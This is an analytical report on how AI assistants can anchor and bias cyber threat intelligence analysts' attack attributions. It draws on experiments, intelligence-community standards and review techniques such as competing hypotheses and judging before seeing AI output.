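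Beck and colleagues' results also give a reason to doubt one of Microsoft's claims. In the phishing trial, the Aware group spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group did, which Bono interprets as analysts using the agent to direct their attention. But most of those emails were at the front of the Aware group's queue, and people may be slower while they are learning a task. Participants in Beck and colleagues' annotation experiment had no verdicts to direct them, yet they spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each later one.

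### Does expertise protect?

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries, who had done the same test three years earlier. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice that the researchers said came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

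Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0%. These percentages include trials where the advice was right, which seem to make up about half the total. In a model restricted to trials with wrong advice, the rates are about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

The cadets were also better at recognising aircraft, so they may have needed advice less. In practice rounds they got 77% right, while the public got 52%, hardly better than guessing. The groups' results still differed after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and for knowledge and experience of AI. Neither knowledge nor experience of AI predicted who followed wrong advice, so the cadets' AI training may not explain their better results. They volunteered through a course at a selective academy and might differ from the public in many other ways.

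Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this may not show serious under-reliance. They count a rejection whenever the advice was right and the person didn't change their answer. The 236 cadets had five easy questions each and got AI advice on about 44% of the questions, which would be about 520 trials, close to the 516 the paper counts. This suggests that the 45% includes people whose answer already matched the advice, in which case it doesn't measure distrust.

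Cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of trials against 4.6%). The description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so this usually sensible habit couldn't help them. A CTI analyst who relies on a vendor's assurance that its assistant is well tested has the same problem if the tests didn't include attribution.

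Studies of doctors are a closer comparison for CTI, because doctors have years of training and have to weigh uncertain evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Twelve of the suggestions were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

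Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested 259 hospital clinicians on patients with acute breathing problems. When an AI made wrong predictions, the share of correct treatment decisions fell from 62% to 50%. The rate of missed treatments rose from 31% to 41%, and the rate of unneeded treatments rose from 40% to 55%. This is consistent with Microsoft's phishing trial, because a 15-point rise in accepted false alarms is well within the range that trial could not rule out.

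Accuracy fell by 10 points among physicians and by 18 among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, whose medical training is shorter. The researchers didn't test whether that difference was statistically significant. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found a much stronger protective effect of training in breast imaging, with an odds ratio of 0.09, but included only 20 trainee doctors. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025), a review of research on AI that explains its output, found conflicting evidence on whether experts show automation bias at all. The reviewers also note that experts rely less on explanations of individual recommendations because they can often decide from the raw data.

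Jabbour and colleagues found another error of omission that could easily occur in CTI. In one version of their test, the AI withheld its wrong predictions and displayed a message that it "defers to you". Clinicians had confirmed beforehand that this message did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. They still missed needed treatments 42% of the time, about as often as when they saw the wrong predictions. Similarly, if an assistant assesses two espionage groups but not a criminal gang, an analyst may treat the gang as less likely, although the assistant has given her no evidence against it.

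Years of experience are a poor measure of the expertise that helps. In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts with less than a year's experience caught 8 to 9 percentage points more of the malicious emails than more experienced analysts did. Bono suggests this is because junior analysts spend more of their day on reported phishing. Senior analysts may know far more about security but be out of practice at that task.

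The same is probably true of attribution. An analyst who has followed Chinese espionage groups for ten years may quickly notice that an assistant has confused two of them, but know no more than a beginner about a ransomware gang that appeared last month. Analysts also seldom get the kind of feedback that the West Point researchers gave after every practice question.

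## How a suggested culprit can anchor an attribution

When an assistant names a suspect without being asked, as Google's assistant named Mustang Panda in Chua's guide, the name may influence what a CTI analyst looks for next. The analyst may then spend weeks working in good faith and end up supporting the assistant's quick guess.

### From a name to a judgement

Suppose the freight company's analyst gives her assistant the malware from the clerk's PDF. It replies that the file is associated with Group A, a state-backed espionage group. The real culprit is Group B, a criminal gang that uses the same malware. She could reach the wrong answer like this:

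1. The assistant names Group A.
2. She searches vendors' reports and her own logs under that name.
3. She finds matching reports, because researchers have published a lot about Group A.
4. She reads ambiguous evidence as support. The intruder's office hours fit Group A's time zone, and she doesn't check how many other groups work the same hours.
5. She writes "Group A, high confidence" when the evidence supports only "possibly Group A".

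Each step is reasonable on its own, and analysts routinely look up suspects. But a search for Group A returns reports about Group A no matter who carried out the attack, so finding them is very little evidence that Group A was responsible.

Researchers have measured only parts of this sequence, and none of it with CTI analysts.

| Step | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|
| **1. The assistant names a group** | Manuals and research designs describe it, but give no figures for how often assistants do it unasked |
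| **2. The analyst searches under that name** | Nothing |
| **3. She finds matching reports** | Nothing |
| **4. She reads ambiguous evidence as support** | People recruited online overestimated the guilt of a country with a bad reputation, without any AI suggestion |
| **5. She writes a firmer judgement** | Pathology experts were more confident when they had an AI's estimate |

No published experiment appears to have given CTI analysts a culprit suggested by a language model and measured whether their attributions changed. *Cry Wolf* (2020) presents a platform for experiments on security analysts and a plan to study anchoring with it. Its test cases are simulated "impossible travel" alarms, in which someone seems to log in from two distant places too quickly to have traveled between them, so that study would be about SOC alerts rather than attribution.

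Some research systems carry out the second and third steps themselves. Rani and Shukla (2025), in *AURA*, describe a group of agents that attribute attacks and answer follow-up questions. The output is a pair:

AURA(Q) = (A, J)

where Q is the analyst's question, A is the predicted attacker and J is a written justification. A has to come from a set of known attackers, so the formal description leaves no room for an unknown group. A is also one of the inputs to J. The justification therefore explains why the chosen group fits, and it can do that without mentioning any rival.

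The system keeps earlier attributions in memory and uses them to clarify later questions. If the analyst asks what else "this group" has attacked, the system replaces the phrase with the name from the earlier attribution before it searches. This makes the search more precise, but if that attribution was wrong, the system would search for the wrong group, even if the analyst never typed its name.

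An analyst can influence the assistant too. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) tested six open-source language models and found that numbers in the prompt mostly shifted their answers in the same direction, though by very different amounts. The tests didn't involve attribution. If naming a suspect has a similar effect, an analyst who writes "I'm 80% sure this is Group A, do you agree?" may mistake an answer shaped by her own opinion for independent support.

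### Measuring the pull

Karen Jacowitz and Daniel Kahneman, two psychologists, proposed a way to measure anchoring in 1995. Researchers give two groups of people the same question but different anchors, and calculate

anchoring index = (median answer of the high-anchor group − median answer of the low-anchor group) / (high anchor − low anchor)

In an invented example, 60 analysts read the same case file and estimate the probability that Group A was responsible. Half of them first see an assistant's estimate of 80%, and the other half see 30%. Their median estimates are 65% and 45%, respectively. The anchoring index is (65 − 45) / (80 − 30) = 0.4. It would be 0 if the suggestions had made no difference, and 1 if the medians were as far apart as the suggestions.

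The index needs numbers, but an assistant often gives only a name. Researchers could instead suggest Group A as the culprit to half the analysts and Group B to the other half, then compare how many in each half blame Group A.

A positive index doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake. In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's experiments, the anchor was irrelevant, so people had no good reason to move towards it. But an assistant's estimate may contain information, so an analyst could be wrong to ignore it completely.

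One way to separate the two is to show some analysts the suggestion before the case file and others after it. Both groups would end up with the same information, so if the index were 0.4 for the first group and 0.2 for the second, the difference would be due to the order. Another way is to tell the analysts, truthfully, that a computer picked the number at random. They should then ignore it, so any index above zero would measure a bias.

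### Counting one clue twice

An analyst can also become overconfident without anchoring, by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose only Groups A and B could have attacked the freight company, and the analyst starts by thinking them equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1. She then finds that the malware overlaps with code from Group A's earlier attacks, and judges this overlap to be three times as likely if Group A is responsible as if Group B is. The odds become 3 to 1 in favour of Group A, which is a probability of 75%.

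Next she asks her assistant, which names Group A. She knows that it picks the right one of two groups 80% of the time, so she treats its answer as new evidence worth 4 to 1. She multiplies her earlier odds of 3 to 1 by 4 and gets 12 to 1, a probability of 12/13, or about 92%.

But the assistant named Group A because of the same overlap. She has already counted that, so the right answer is still 75%. The correct calculation is

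new odds = old odds × weight of the overlap × weight of the suggestion, given the overlap

The last weight is 1 if the assistant would have named Group A from this overlap no matter who was responsible. She needs to know how much the answer adds to what she already has, and the assistant's 80% accuracy, even if genuine, only measures how good it is on its own. If the assistant had also read a private report that she hadn't seen, the last weight might be 1.5, which would make the odds 4.5 to 1, or about 82%.

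At a 75% probability of being responsible, Group A would be innocent in 25 of 100 cases like this one, but readers who believed the 92% figure would expect it to be innocent in only about eight.

The extra confidence also persists after contrary evidence. Suppose the analyst learns that the attacker's server favours Group B by 3 to 1. The correct odds return to even, but her 12 to 1 odds on Group A fall only to 4 to 1, so she still gives Group A an 80% chance. If she is also anchored, she will give the server evidence too little weight and her estimate for Group A will stay above 80%.

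Circular reporting makes this worse. If she also finds two vendors' posts that rely on the same overlap, and counts each as 2-to-1 evidence, her original odds of 12 to 1 become 48 to 1, or 98%. Alevizos and Dekker propose software that raises a threat's credibility score when two independent sources agree. Such software would make the same mistake if it treated an assistant's answer and the vendor report behind it as independent.

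### What experiments show

*Sound the alarm! Updating beliefs and degradative cyber operations* (Gomez, 2019) comes closest to testing attribution. Participants read short fictional scenarios about a cyberattack and judged how likely it was that a suspected country was responsible. They were recruited online to stand in for political leaders, and the suspicion didn't come from an AI.

In a blog post with the same title, Gomez reports that participants tended to overestimate the suspected country's guilt, despite contrary information, if it had a history of aggression, and that the order of the information also affected their estimates. The scenario gave both the general probability that a state is behind such an attack and the accuracy of attribution, which was high. When the accuracy came first, participants put the suspect's probability of guilt noticeably above the general probability.

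A good investigation should raise the probability somewhat. A note in the article puts the correct probability below 14.3%. Accurate attribution can easily produce a figure this low when the suspected kind of attacker is rare. In an invented example, states carry out 40 of 1,000 attacks, and investigators are right 80% of the time about whether a state was involved. They correctly blame a state for 32 attacks and wrongly blame one for 192 of the other 960, so only 32 of their 224 accusations, or 14.3%, are right.

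A threat intelligence analyst may know her assistant's accuracy score but not how often the suspected group attacks companies like hers. If the assistant blames Group A for an attack on a freight company, and Group A almost never attacks freight companies, she should trust that answer less than the accuracy score alone would justify.

Gomez (2020), in *Bias and Misperception in Cyberspace*, later wrote that participants consistently blamed a known adversary "irrespective of available information". This is a stronger claim than the one in the blog post, which was that people did use the information, but how much they used it depended on their beliefs and the order in which they received it. The milder claim is probably safer. *Cyberattacks and public opinion* also reports a mixed pattern among 2,025 Americans, who supported retaliation less when attribution was less certain but gave rivals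 the benefit of the doubt less often than they gave it to allies.

Specialists may do better. According to Gomez, people with more knowledge of the field came closer to the rational answer. In *Learning to trust Skynet*, Whyte (2023) ran two experiments on AI and cyber conflict and similarly found that technical expertise helped people judge how credible an input was. But the benefit shrank when participants believed a human was involved, and they became willing to act on less information. So if an analyst passes on the assistant's suspect under her own name, readers of her report may ask for less evidence than they would have asked of the software.

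The best evidence on experts who receive AI suggestions comes from medicine. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, the experts judged the same images with an image-recognition model's estimate beside each one. The model was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

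In a statistical model of the experts' second estimates, the expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44. Without the model's constant term, an expert who first said 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would answer about 29%. The AI's weight was 0.48 when experts had ten seconds per image and 0.41 when they had no time limit.

Rosbach and colleagues call this anchoring, but a weight of 0.44 isn't obviously too high. They cite research suggesting that a weight of about one half is rational for independent advice, and that people usually give it only about 0.3. The AI's advice also reduced the experts' average error, from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without a time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. The AI influenced the experts less when its estimate was worse than their own, but they still couldn't reliably ignore it when it was wrong.

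The results look worse when estimates are scored only as right or wrong. Pathologists need to know whether a sample contains at least 25% tumour cells, because direct DNA sequencing depends on it. In 29 of the 560 assisted estimates, correct advice moved an expert from the wrong side of that threshold to the right side. In 38, or about 7%, wrong advice did the opposite. Attribution is more like this threshold judgement than the percentage estimate, because a report that names a group is either right or wrong.

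These figures probably overstate the AI's influence, because no comparison group judged the images twice without it. An expert's estimate could drift from 27% to 23% over two weeks, and so cross the threshold, without any advice. The weight of 0.44 is probably too high as well, because the AI's and the expert's estimates were based on the same tissue and would partly agree even if the expert had ignored the AI.

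The experts' average confidence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 out of 5 when they had the AI. Some of this increase was justified, because their estimates improved. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. People relied on it more when they felt confident in their assisted answers, so confidence would be a poor sign that an expert had checked the advice.

It is hard to know whether the effect would be larger or smaller in CTI. The pathology experts made a quick visual estimate and couldn't look for more evidence. An analyst with three weeks has time to find evidence that clears Group A, but she could also spend that time collecting reports about the group.

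### How a model merges two attackers

Anchoring on a suggested culprit does more harm when such suggestions are often wrong. In *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested general and security-specific models on threat intelligence tasks. GPT-5 scored highest at attributing campaigns but got only 71% right, though newer models may do better.

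Shared tools and servers caused some of the failures. To attribute an attack, a system may extract names of groups, malware and servers from many reports and connect those that appear together. Two attacks that used the same server then look closely related, and the model may attribute both to the same group. But different groups can rent from the same hosting company, buy the same malware or download the same public attack script. A report may also mention two groups in one paragraph only to compare them.

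In one case, two attackers exploited the same flaw in BIG-IP, a line of network devices made by F5. They used the same public script and for a time shared internet addresses through a hosting company known for tolerating criminals. Their malicious payloads and target industries differed, but the system attributed both attacks to one group because it relied heavily on shared file hashes and infrastructure. Further analysis showed that one group had also deliberately imitated the other's working rhythm.

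Meng and colleagues describe another error, involving the 2023 attacks on users of MOVEit, a file-transfer program. The activity was attributed to a group called Silence because of a downloader named Truebot, although later evidence pointed only to the criminal group Cl0p. They also use servers that appeared in several campaigns linked to the group MuddyWater to explain how a model might merge separate campaigns, but they don't report that a model did this.

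An analyst who opens the sources won't find such a mistake if each source is accurate, and a search for Group A's name is unlikely to turn up who else used the server.

The researchers also changed details that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the report's date or the victim's region or industry, and checked whether the model still named the same group. Correcting the answers this way raised accuracy in campaign attribution by about 4 to 8 percentage points. The test makes sense for dates, but industry can be real evidence. The freight company's analyst learned something useful when she found that all three recipients of the email were in shipping.

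### A clue planted for investigators

Some attackers plant false clues. In February 2018, the Olympic Destroyer malware disrupted computer systems at the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Gomez notes that people initially assumed North Korea was responsible because of the political situation on the peninsula.

The malware contained a clue that fitted this assumption. Researchers at Kaspersky, a Russian security company, found that a hidden record of the tools used to build it matched malware from Lazarus, a North Korean group. But the record didn't fit the rest of the program, so they concluded that somebody had forged it. In 2020, American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over a series of attacks that included this one. The charges alone don't prove who was responsible, but the forged record is good evidence that somebody wanted investigators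 to blame Lazarus.

Forgery limits how much a clue can prove. Suppose Lazarus always left a particular record in its malware, and other attackers copied it in one attack out of four. Analysts would then be only 1 / 0.25 = 4 times as likely to find the record if Lazarus was responsible than if another attacker was. A more exact match wouldn't raise that number, because a good forgery matches exactly too. Software that ranks suspects by similarity would put the group being framed at the top of the list.

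The attack happened before analysts had language-model assistants, so it provides no direct evidence of how they respond to one. It is also unclear how much the forged record influenced the first guesses, since politics alone could explain them. An assistant that repeated the forged clue would have appeared to give investigators a third reason to suspect North Korea, in addition to politics and the forged record, but its suggestion would have rested on that same record.

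Intelligence services have long trained people to expect this. *Review of human decision-making during computer security incident analysis* (2019), a later version of Spring and Illari's review, describes a training text by Richards Heuer for CIA analysts. The text covers anchoring and planted evidence, and teaches analysts to compare rival hypotheses.

### When a suggestion helps

An assistant can also name a group that the analyst would never have considered. If she is deciding between Groups A and B and the culprit is Group C, more evidence about A and B won't lead her to the right answer. If the assistant suggests Group C, she might give it only a 5% chance, but evidence that favours Group C over the others by 40 to 1 would then raise its probability to 68%. If she had given it no chance, the same evidence would have left it at zero.

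A suggestion can also counter a bias the analyst already has. If the freight company's head of security has been saying "it's the Russians" since the morning, an assistant that suggests a criminal gang from elsewhere may weaken that anchor. The 29 corrected estimates in the pathology study are the closest measured example of this benefit.

### One name or a ranked list

Meng and colleagues recommend that models give a ranked list of hypotheses, with their uncertainty, when sources disagree. Their test template has room for several suspects, each scored from 0 to 1, and a place to list signs for and against a false flag. AURA returns a single name. Neither team tested which format leads human analysts to better attributions, so the comparison below relies mostly on reasoning.

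| Situation | One named culprit | Ranked list |
|---|---|---|
| **The first choice is right** | The analyst gets there quickly | She may waste time on weak rivals or talk herself out of the right answer |
| **The first choice is wrong** | She has to think of an alternative herself | The right group may be further down |
| **The culprit isn't suggested at all** | She may notice that the assistant considered only one group | The list may look complete |
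| **The suggestion rests on a shared or planted clue** | She may not learn that other groups fit it | She can see that several groups fit it, if the list gives reasons |

An analyst who receives a list of possible culprits may still anchor on the first entry. Suppose a model's first choice is right in 60 of 100 cases, and the right group is among its top three in 85. An analyst who always picks the first entry will be right 60 times, the same as if she had accepted a single name from the model.

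To do better with the list, she has to pick the right group in more than 60 of the 85 cases where the list includes it, or about 71%. If she picks correctly 80% of the time, she will be right in 68 cases, but at 65% she will be right in only about 55 and would have done better with the single name. A list is therefore most useful to an analyst who has evidence that the model didn't use, such as the email and the server logs in the freight case.

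If a model gives Group A a probability of 60%, Group B 25% and Group C 15%, the total is 100%, which leaves no chance that the attacker is a group nobody has named yet. The list needs a "none of these" entry with its own probability.

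## Review practices and whether they work

A "none of these" entry is an easy check on one kind of answer. Security teams also use broader checks, and the best count of these comes from Bromiley, who surveyed 536 security and IT staff in general. Of the respondents, 52% review their AI periodically, 49% examine what went wrong after an incident, 41% run the AI beside their existing systems, and 29% compare it with industry benchmarks.

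A periodic review covers the tool only as it was that day, and the vendor may change the model a week later. Examining failures works only when somebody has noticed one. Running the AI alongside the old system is more useful because people can immediately investigate where the two disagree. A CTI team could do this by having an analyst and an assistant work on the same case separately, but this saves the analyst no time.

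### What teams measure

Bromiley also asked which measures of success teams track. Some of them can improve while the tool gets worse.

| Measure | Share who track it | What a good result could hide |
|---|---|---|
| **Time and cost saved** | 45% | Analysts have stopped checking |
| **Fewer false alarms** | 41% | The AI flags less of everything, including attacks |
| **Quality of AI-generated threat intelligence** | 39% | Readers like the reports, but the reports are wrong |
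| **Precision:** the share of flags that are real threats | 37% | Missed attacks |
| **Recall:** the share of real threats that the AI flags | 25% | False alarms |
| **False-positive rate:** the share of harmless events that the AI flags | 17% | Missed attacks |

Suppose an SOC gets 1,000 alerts, of which 20 are real attacks. The AI flags 25 alerts, and 15 of those are real. Its precision is 15/25, or 60%, its recall is 15/20, or 75%, and its false-positive rate is 10/980, or about 1%. The team then makes the AI stricter, and it flags only ten alerts, nine of them real. False alarms fall from ten to one, but recall also falls, from 75% to 45%.

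Recall is harder to measure than the number of false alarms because somebody has to search the discarded alerts for attacks. The quality of threat intelligence is the measure closest to CTI work, but Bromiley doesn't report how the 39% judge it.

Many teams haven't written down how staff may use the tools. Strict policies govern generative AI at 41% of organisations, while 39% use it informally with no policy. When Bromiley asked about governance, 63% of respondents said they lacked visibility into where their organisation uses AI models and what the models expose. One respondent described the job as "Draft governance and provide advice for leadership to ignore".

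### American rules for intelligence analysts

The US government has published much more detailed rules. They bind its intelligence agencies and not private companies, but a CTI team can copy them for free. Congress ordered common standards in 2004, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a badly mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, turned them into a directive. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually known as ICD 203, requires analysts to:

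- describe how good their sources are, including possible bias and deception
- explain how uncertain they are and why
- separate the underlying information from assumptions and judgements
- assess plausible alternatives
- explain whether a judgement has changed since the last report.

The directive also fixes the meaning of words for likelihood. Analysts choose one of two sets of terms, of which this is the first:

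| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

The scale's ranges are wide. If an analyst's judgements are accurate, Group A will be innocent in 20 to 45 of every 100 cases where she writes that it is "likely" to be responsible. But without a scale, one reader may take "likely" to mean 55% and another 90%.

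According to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards* page, the director last approved the standards in June 2023. They don't mention AI, which ODNI covers in other documents. ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or ICD 505, makes staff responsible for any analysis they base on AI. Staff must be able to challenge and reject the AI's findings, and agencies must audit their AI periodically. Recipients must be told when AI has produced or "substantially influenced" the data they receive, for example through a watermark, unless security or operational reasons prevent it.

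"Substantially influenced" leaves a lot to the analyst's judgement. An assistant can influence a case early by suggesting how to frame the question or which group to search for. An analyst who writes every word of the report herself might honestly see no reason to label it. Most of the directive also doesn't apply to free public AI tools that an agency uses lawfully and unmodified, on the same terms as everyone else, so a report that relies on a free chatbot may need no label under this rule.

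A separate standard from December 2024 covers citations. It includes rules for citing generative AI, according to Federal News Network. Pangea Research writes in its guide to the standard that analysts have to cite an AI tool as they would any other source, with enough detail for a reader to judge the tool's contribution. Mason's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT* reproduces one of the standard's examples. The example names the platform and gives the whole prompt, a request for a formal report on Beijing with citations from *National Geographic*.

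A saved prompt shows whether the analyst asked a leading question, such as "Which Russian group did this?" The team should save the answer too, because the same prompt can produce different text the next day.

The rules may change again. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a bill from May 2026, has sections on standards for analysis and on labelling AI output used in choosing military targets. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief called for standards that cover the data an AI tool uses, the prompts, and the reasons for choosing a model, but warned that such standards can become a "performative" exercise.

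Written rules don't stop every false report. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes one that circulated across the American military in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. The report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to the article's sources, somebody had used AI to produce it, and the military began planning a response. This wasn't a cyber case, but a false attribution could spread the same way, because each new reader may assume that an earlier reader checked it.

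### Tracing claims to sources

The most basic check is to open the source behind each claim and find the passage that supports it. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* requires a citation wherever a judgement, an alternative or a confidence level depends on a source. Most vendors' assistants cite less than this. They may link to a report about a piece of malware but cite nothing for the conclusion that a group used it against a particular victim.

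*Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) describes what an AI tool would have to do for an analyst to meet ICD 203. McMahon, a senior US government intelligence analyst, wants the tool to cite original documents, mark exact quotations, and keep facts separate from descriptions of them. In his example, a surveillance team sees a suspected spy drive through stop lights and go the wrong way down a one-way street. An AI summary that says only that the suspect drove "evasively" gives an interpretation instead of the evidence. The equivalent in the freight case would be writing "the intruder kept Group A's office hours" instead of listing the login times.

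Analysts also have to trace claims back past the first link. According to Pangea Research, the 2024 standard requires analysts to name the original creator of data they get through another provider. In the earlier example, an analyst who did this would discover that the two vendors' posts rest on the same malware overlap, and would avoid the double counting that raised Group A's probability from 75% to 92%.

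If each claim takes four minutes to trace, a report with 30 claims takes two hours to check. An analyst with less time should start with the claims that would change the conclusion if they were false. ICD 203 helps identify these because it requires analysts to state any assumption that serves as the "linchpin" of an argument.

Earlier studies suggest that tracing works well for some errors. The analyst in the university SOC who asked where a web address came from discovered that the companion had invented it, and Microsoft's threat research team has software look up file hashes before a person reviews the draft. But tracing can't find what a draft leaves out, and it may miss a wrong inference from accurate sources, such as when a model treats two attackers who share a server as one.

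Some teams check the assistant's answers by asking it to explain its reasoning, but this is a weak check. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence in earlier research that explanations and similar forms of transparency help people trust AI the right amount. An explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts missed far more attacks when they saw a wrong verdict with a plausible explanation, though the trial couldn't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the verdict.

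### Judging before seeing the output

An analyst can also write down her own answer before she looks at the assistant's. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts a quick reaction and makes a person think. It should reduce anchoring, because she has already considered the evidence when she sees the name the assistant suggests. It takes only a few minutes if she notes her suspects and rough probabilities, but much longer if she works through the whole case first.

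Ashktorab and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, in which forcing functions reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the versions that reduced it most. A CTI team that lets its analysts vote on which checks to keep might therefore drop the most useful one.

Forcing people to think worked less well in Ashktorab and colleagues' own experiment, which is closer to drafting a report. In eight tasks each, 34 people wrote answers to questions about company documents with the help of a language model. Some tasks began with an exercise meant to make people think, and in some, the model's text contained false statements. The exercises improved the overall quality of the answers but did not significantly reduce the harm from the false statements.

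Some people wrote a correct answer and then added the model's text, even when the two conflicted. An analyst could easily make the same mistake in an intelligence report by writing that the culprit is unknown, pasting in the assistant's paragraph about Group A as "additional context", and leaving readers to decide which to believe.

A forced early judgement can also lead people to reject good advice. Ashktorab and colleagues found that people who had to formulate an answer first used less of the model's text, which helps only if the text is wrong. Research cited in the pathology study suggests that people tend to give independent advice too little weight once they have formed their own opinion.

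An invented example shows how much depends on what an analyst does when she and her assistant disagree. Working alone, the analyst picks the right one of two suspects in 60 of 100 cases. The assistant does so in 80, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree in 56 cases and are right in 48 of those. In the 44 cases where they disagree, the assistant is right 32 times and the analyst 12 times.

If the analyst always keeps her first answer, she'll be right in 60 cases. If she always switches to the assistant's answer, she'll be right in 80. If she investigates the 44 disagreements and settles 80% of them correctly, she'll be right in about 83, a small gain over always switching for 44 investigations. She would also never look into the eight cases in which she and the assistant agree on the wrong suspect.

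The investigations help much more when the assistant is weaker. If the assistant is also right in only 60 cases, the same procedure raises her total from 60 to about 74. Judging first is therefore most useful for new or obscure groups, about which the assistant has little information.

### A second reviewer

A second analyst may notice what the first one missed, provided she doesn't start from the same conclusion. If she reads a finished draft that names Group A, she can anchor on that name just as the first analyst did. Giving her only the evidence makes her reach her own view, but it takes longer.

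The phishing trial gives a rough idea of how much it matters whether a second reviewer sees the agent's verdict. When the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, analysts missed it 46% of the time if they saw the verdict and 17% of the time if they didn't. Assuming two reviewers' mistakes are independent, both would miss about 21% of these emails if both saw the verdict (0.46 × 0.46), and about 8% if only the first did (0.46 × 0.17). The real figures would probably be higher, because an email that fools one person is more likely to fool another. The trial also used emails in an SOC task, and an attribution gives the second reviewer much more to read.

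Many CTI teams have no second analyst to review a draft. An analyst working alone could exchange drafts with a partner company or someone in their sharing group, after removing private details. They could also ask a different language model for a critique. This takes little effort and may find gaps, but both models may have been trained on the same vendors' reports, so their agreement is weak evidence that the draft is correct.

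Reviewers also need the authority to reject a draft. If a manager has already told the board that Group A was responsible, the second reviewer may correct the spelling but leave the conclusion unchanged.

### Comparing rival hypotheses

Structured analytic techniques are written procedures meant to expose and reduce bias. The best known, the analysis of competing hypotheses, starts with a list of possible explanations. The analyst then checks each item of evidence against every explanation, and rejects the explanations that fit worst. In the freight case, part of the table might look like this:

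| Evidence | Group A (espionage) | Group B (criminal) | Another group |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Malware that Groups A and B both use** | Fits | Fits | Fits less well |
| **Server at a hosting company popular with criminals** | Fits less well | Fits | Unclear |
| **All known recipients in shipping** | Fits | Fits | Fits |

The last row doesn't help to choose between the suspects, because any of them might target shipping companies. An analyst who was thinking only about Group A could have mistaken it for evidence that Group A was responsible.

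Roberts (2025), in *LLM SATs FTW*, a talk for security professionals, complained that structured analytic techniques (SATs) are hard to learn, hard to use and too slow. He built a tool in which a language model lists hypotheses that might answer a question, generates evidence for and against each, and scores them. A person then reviews the resulting table. Roberts tried the tool on the question of who was behind the XZ backdoor, malicious code hidden in a widely used data-compression tool, and summarized the results on his slide only as "Well it depends".

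The Cipher Brief article is more optimistic and argues that AI can now test rival hypotheses "at scale". AI probably can make the table much less work to produce. But if the model supplies the suspects, the evidence and the scores, one mistake can affect all three. The analyst would do better to enter the evidence from her own case file and have the model argue for the suspects she thinks least likely.

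Cognitive scientists dispute whether structured techniques reduce bias. Some conclude that there is no good evidence they do and that they may add new biases, but American intelligence agencies continue to promote them. Many practitioners find the techniques helpful but don't think they can replace expertise.

One reason for doubt is that a table of ticks and crosses gives weak and strong evidence the same weight. Suppose two items count against Group B, each by odds of 1.5 to 1, and one item counts against Group A by 10 to 1. An analyst who counts the crosses will prefer Group A, which has only one. But the combined odds against Group B are 2.25 to 1 (1.5 × 1.5), so the evidence favours Group B by 10 to 2.25, or more than 4 to 1. Copying the same vendor's claim into three rows would distort the count further.

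The technique leaves a record that a colleague can criticise, even if it doesn't make the analyst less biased. A reviewer can see which suspects the analyst considered and ask why the server appears in only one row. She can't do that with a paragraph that only names Group A. It is still uncertain whether this benefit is worth several hours per case.

### Training against confirmation bias

Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) report more encouraging results for training in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*. They tested people who assess dangers such as floods, terrorism and nuclear accidents for a European government. The 56 analysts with complete results made up more than half of all such analysts in the country. The researchers compared them with 116 master's students in risk-related programmes. None of the participants were recruited as CTI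 analysts.

All participants took a test, heard a 15-minute lecture on biases, and worked through a business case based on the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*. They then took a second test with different questions of the same kind. Some questions were puzzles about how to test a rule. A CTI version might be "every attack with this malware comes from Group A". To test it, an analyst should look for attacks with the malware and for attacks by other groups. A search for Group A's name produces more attacks by Group A, which can't disprove the rule.

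The analysts showed less confirmation bias than the students, both on questions about national risks and on general ones. Both groups improved significantly after only about 40 minutes of training (p < 0.001), and by about the same amount. This suggests that professionals can benefit from the training despite their experience and established habits.

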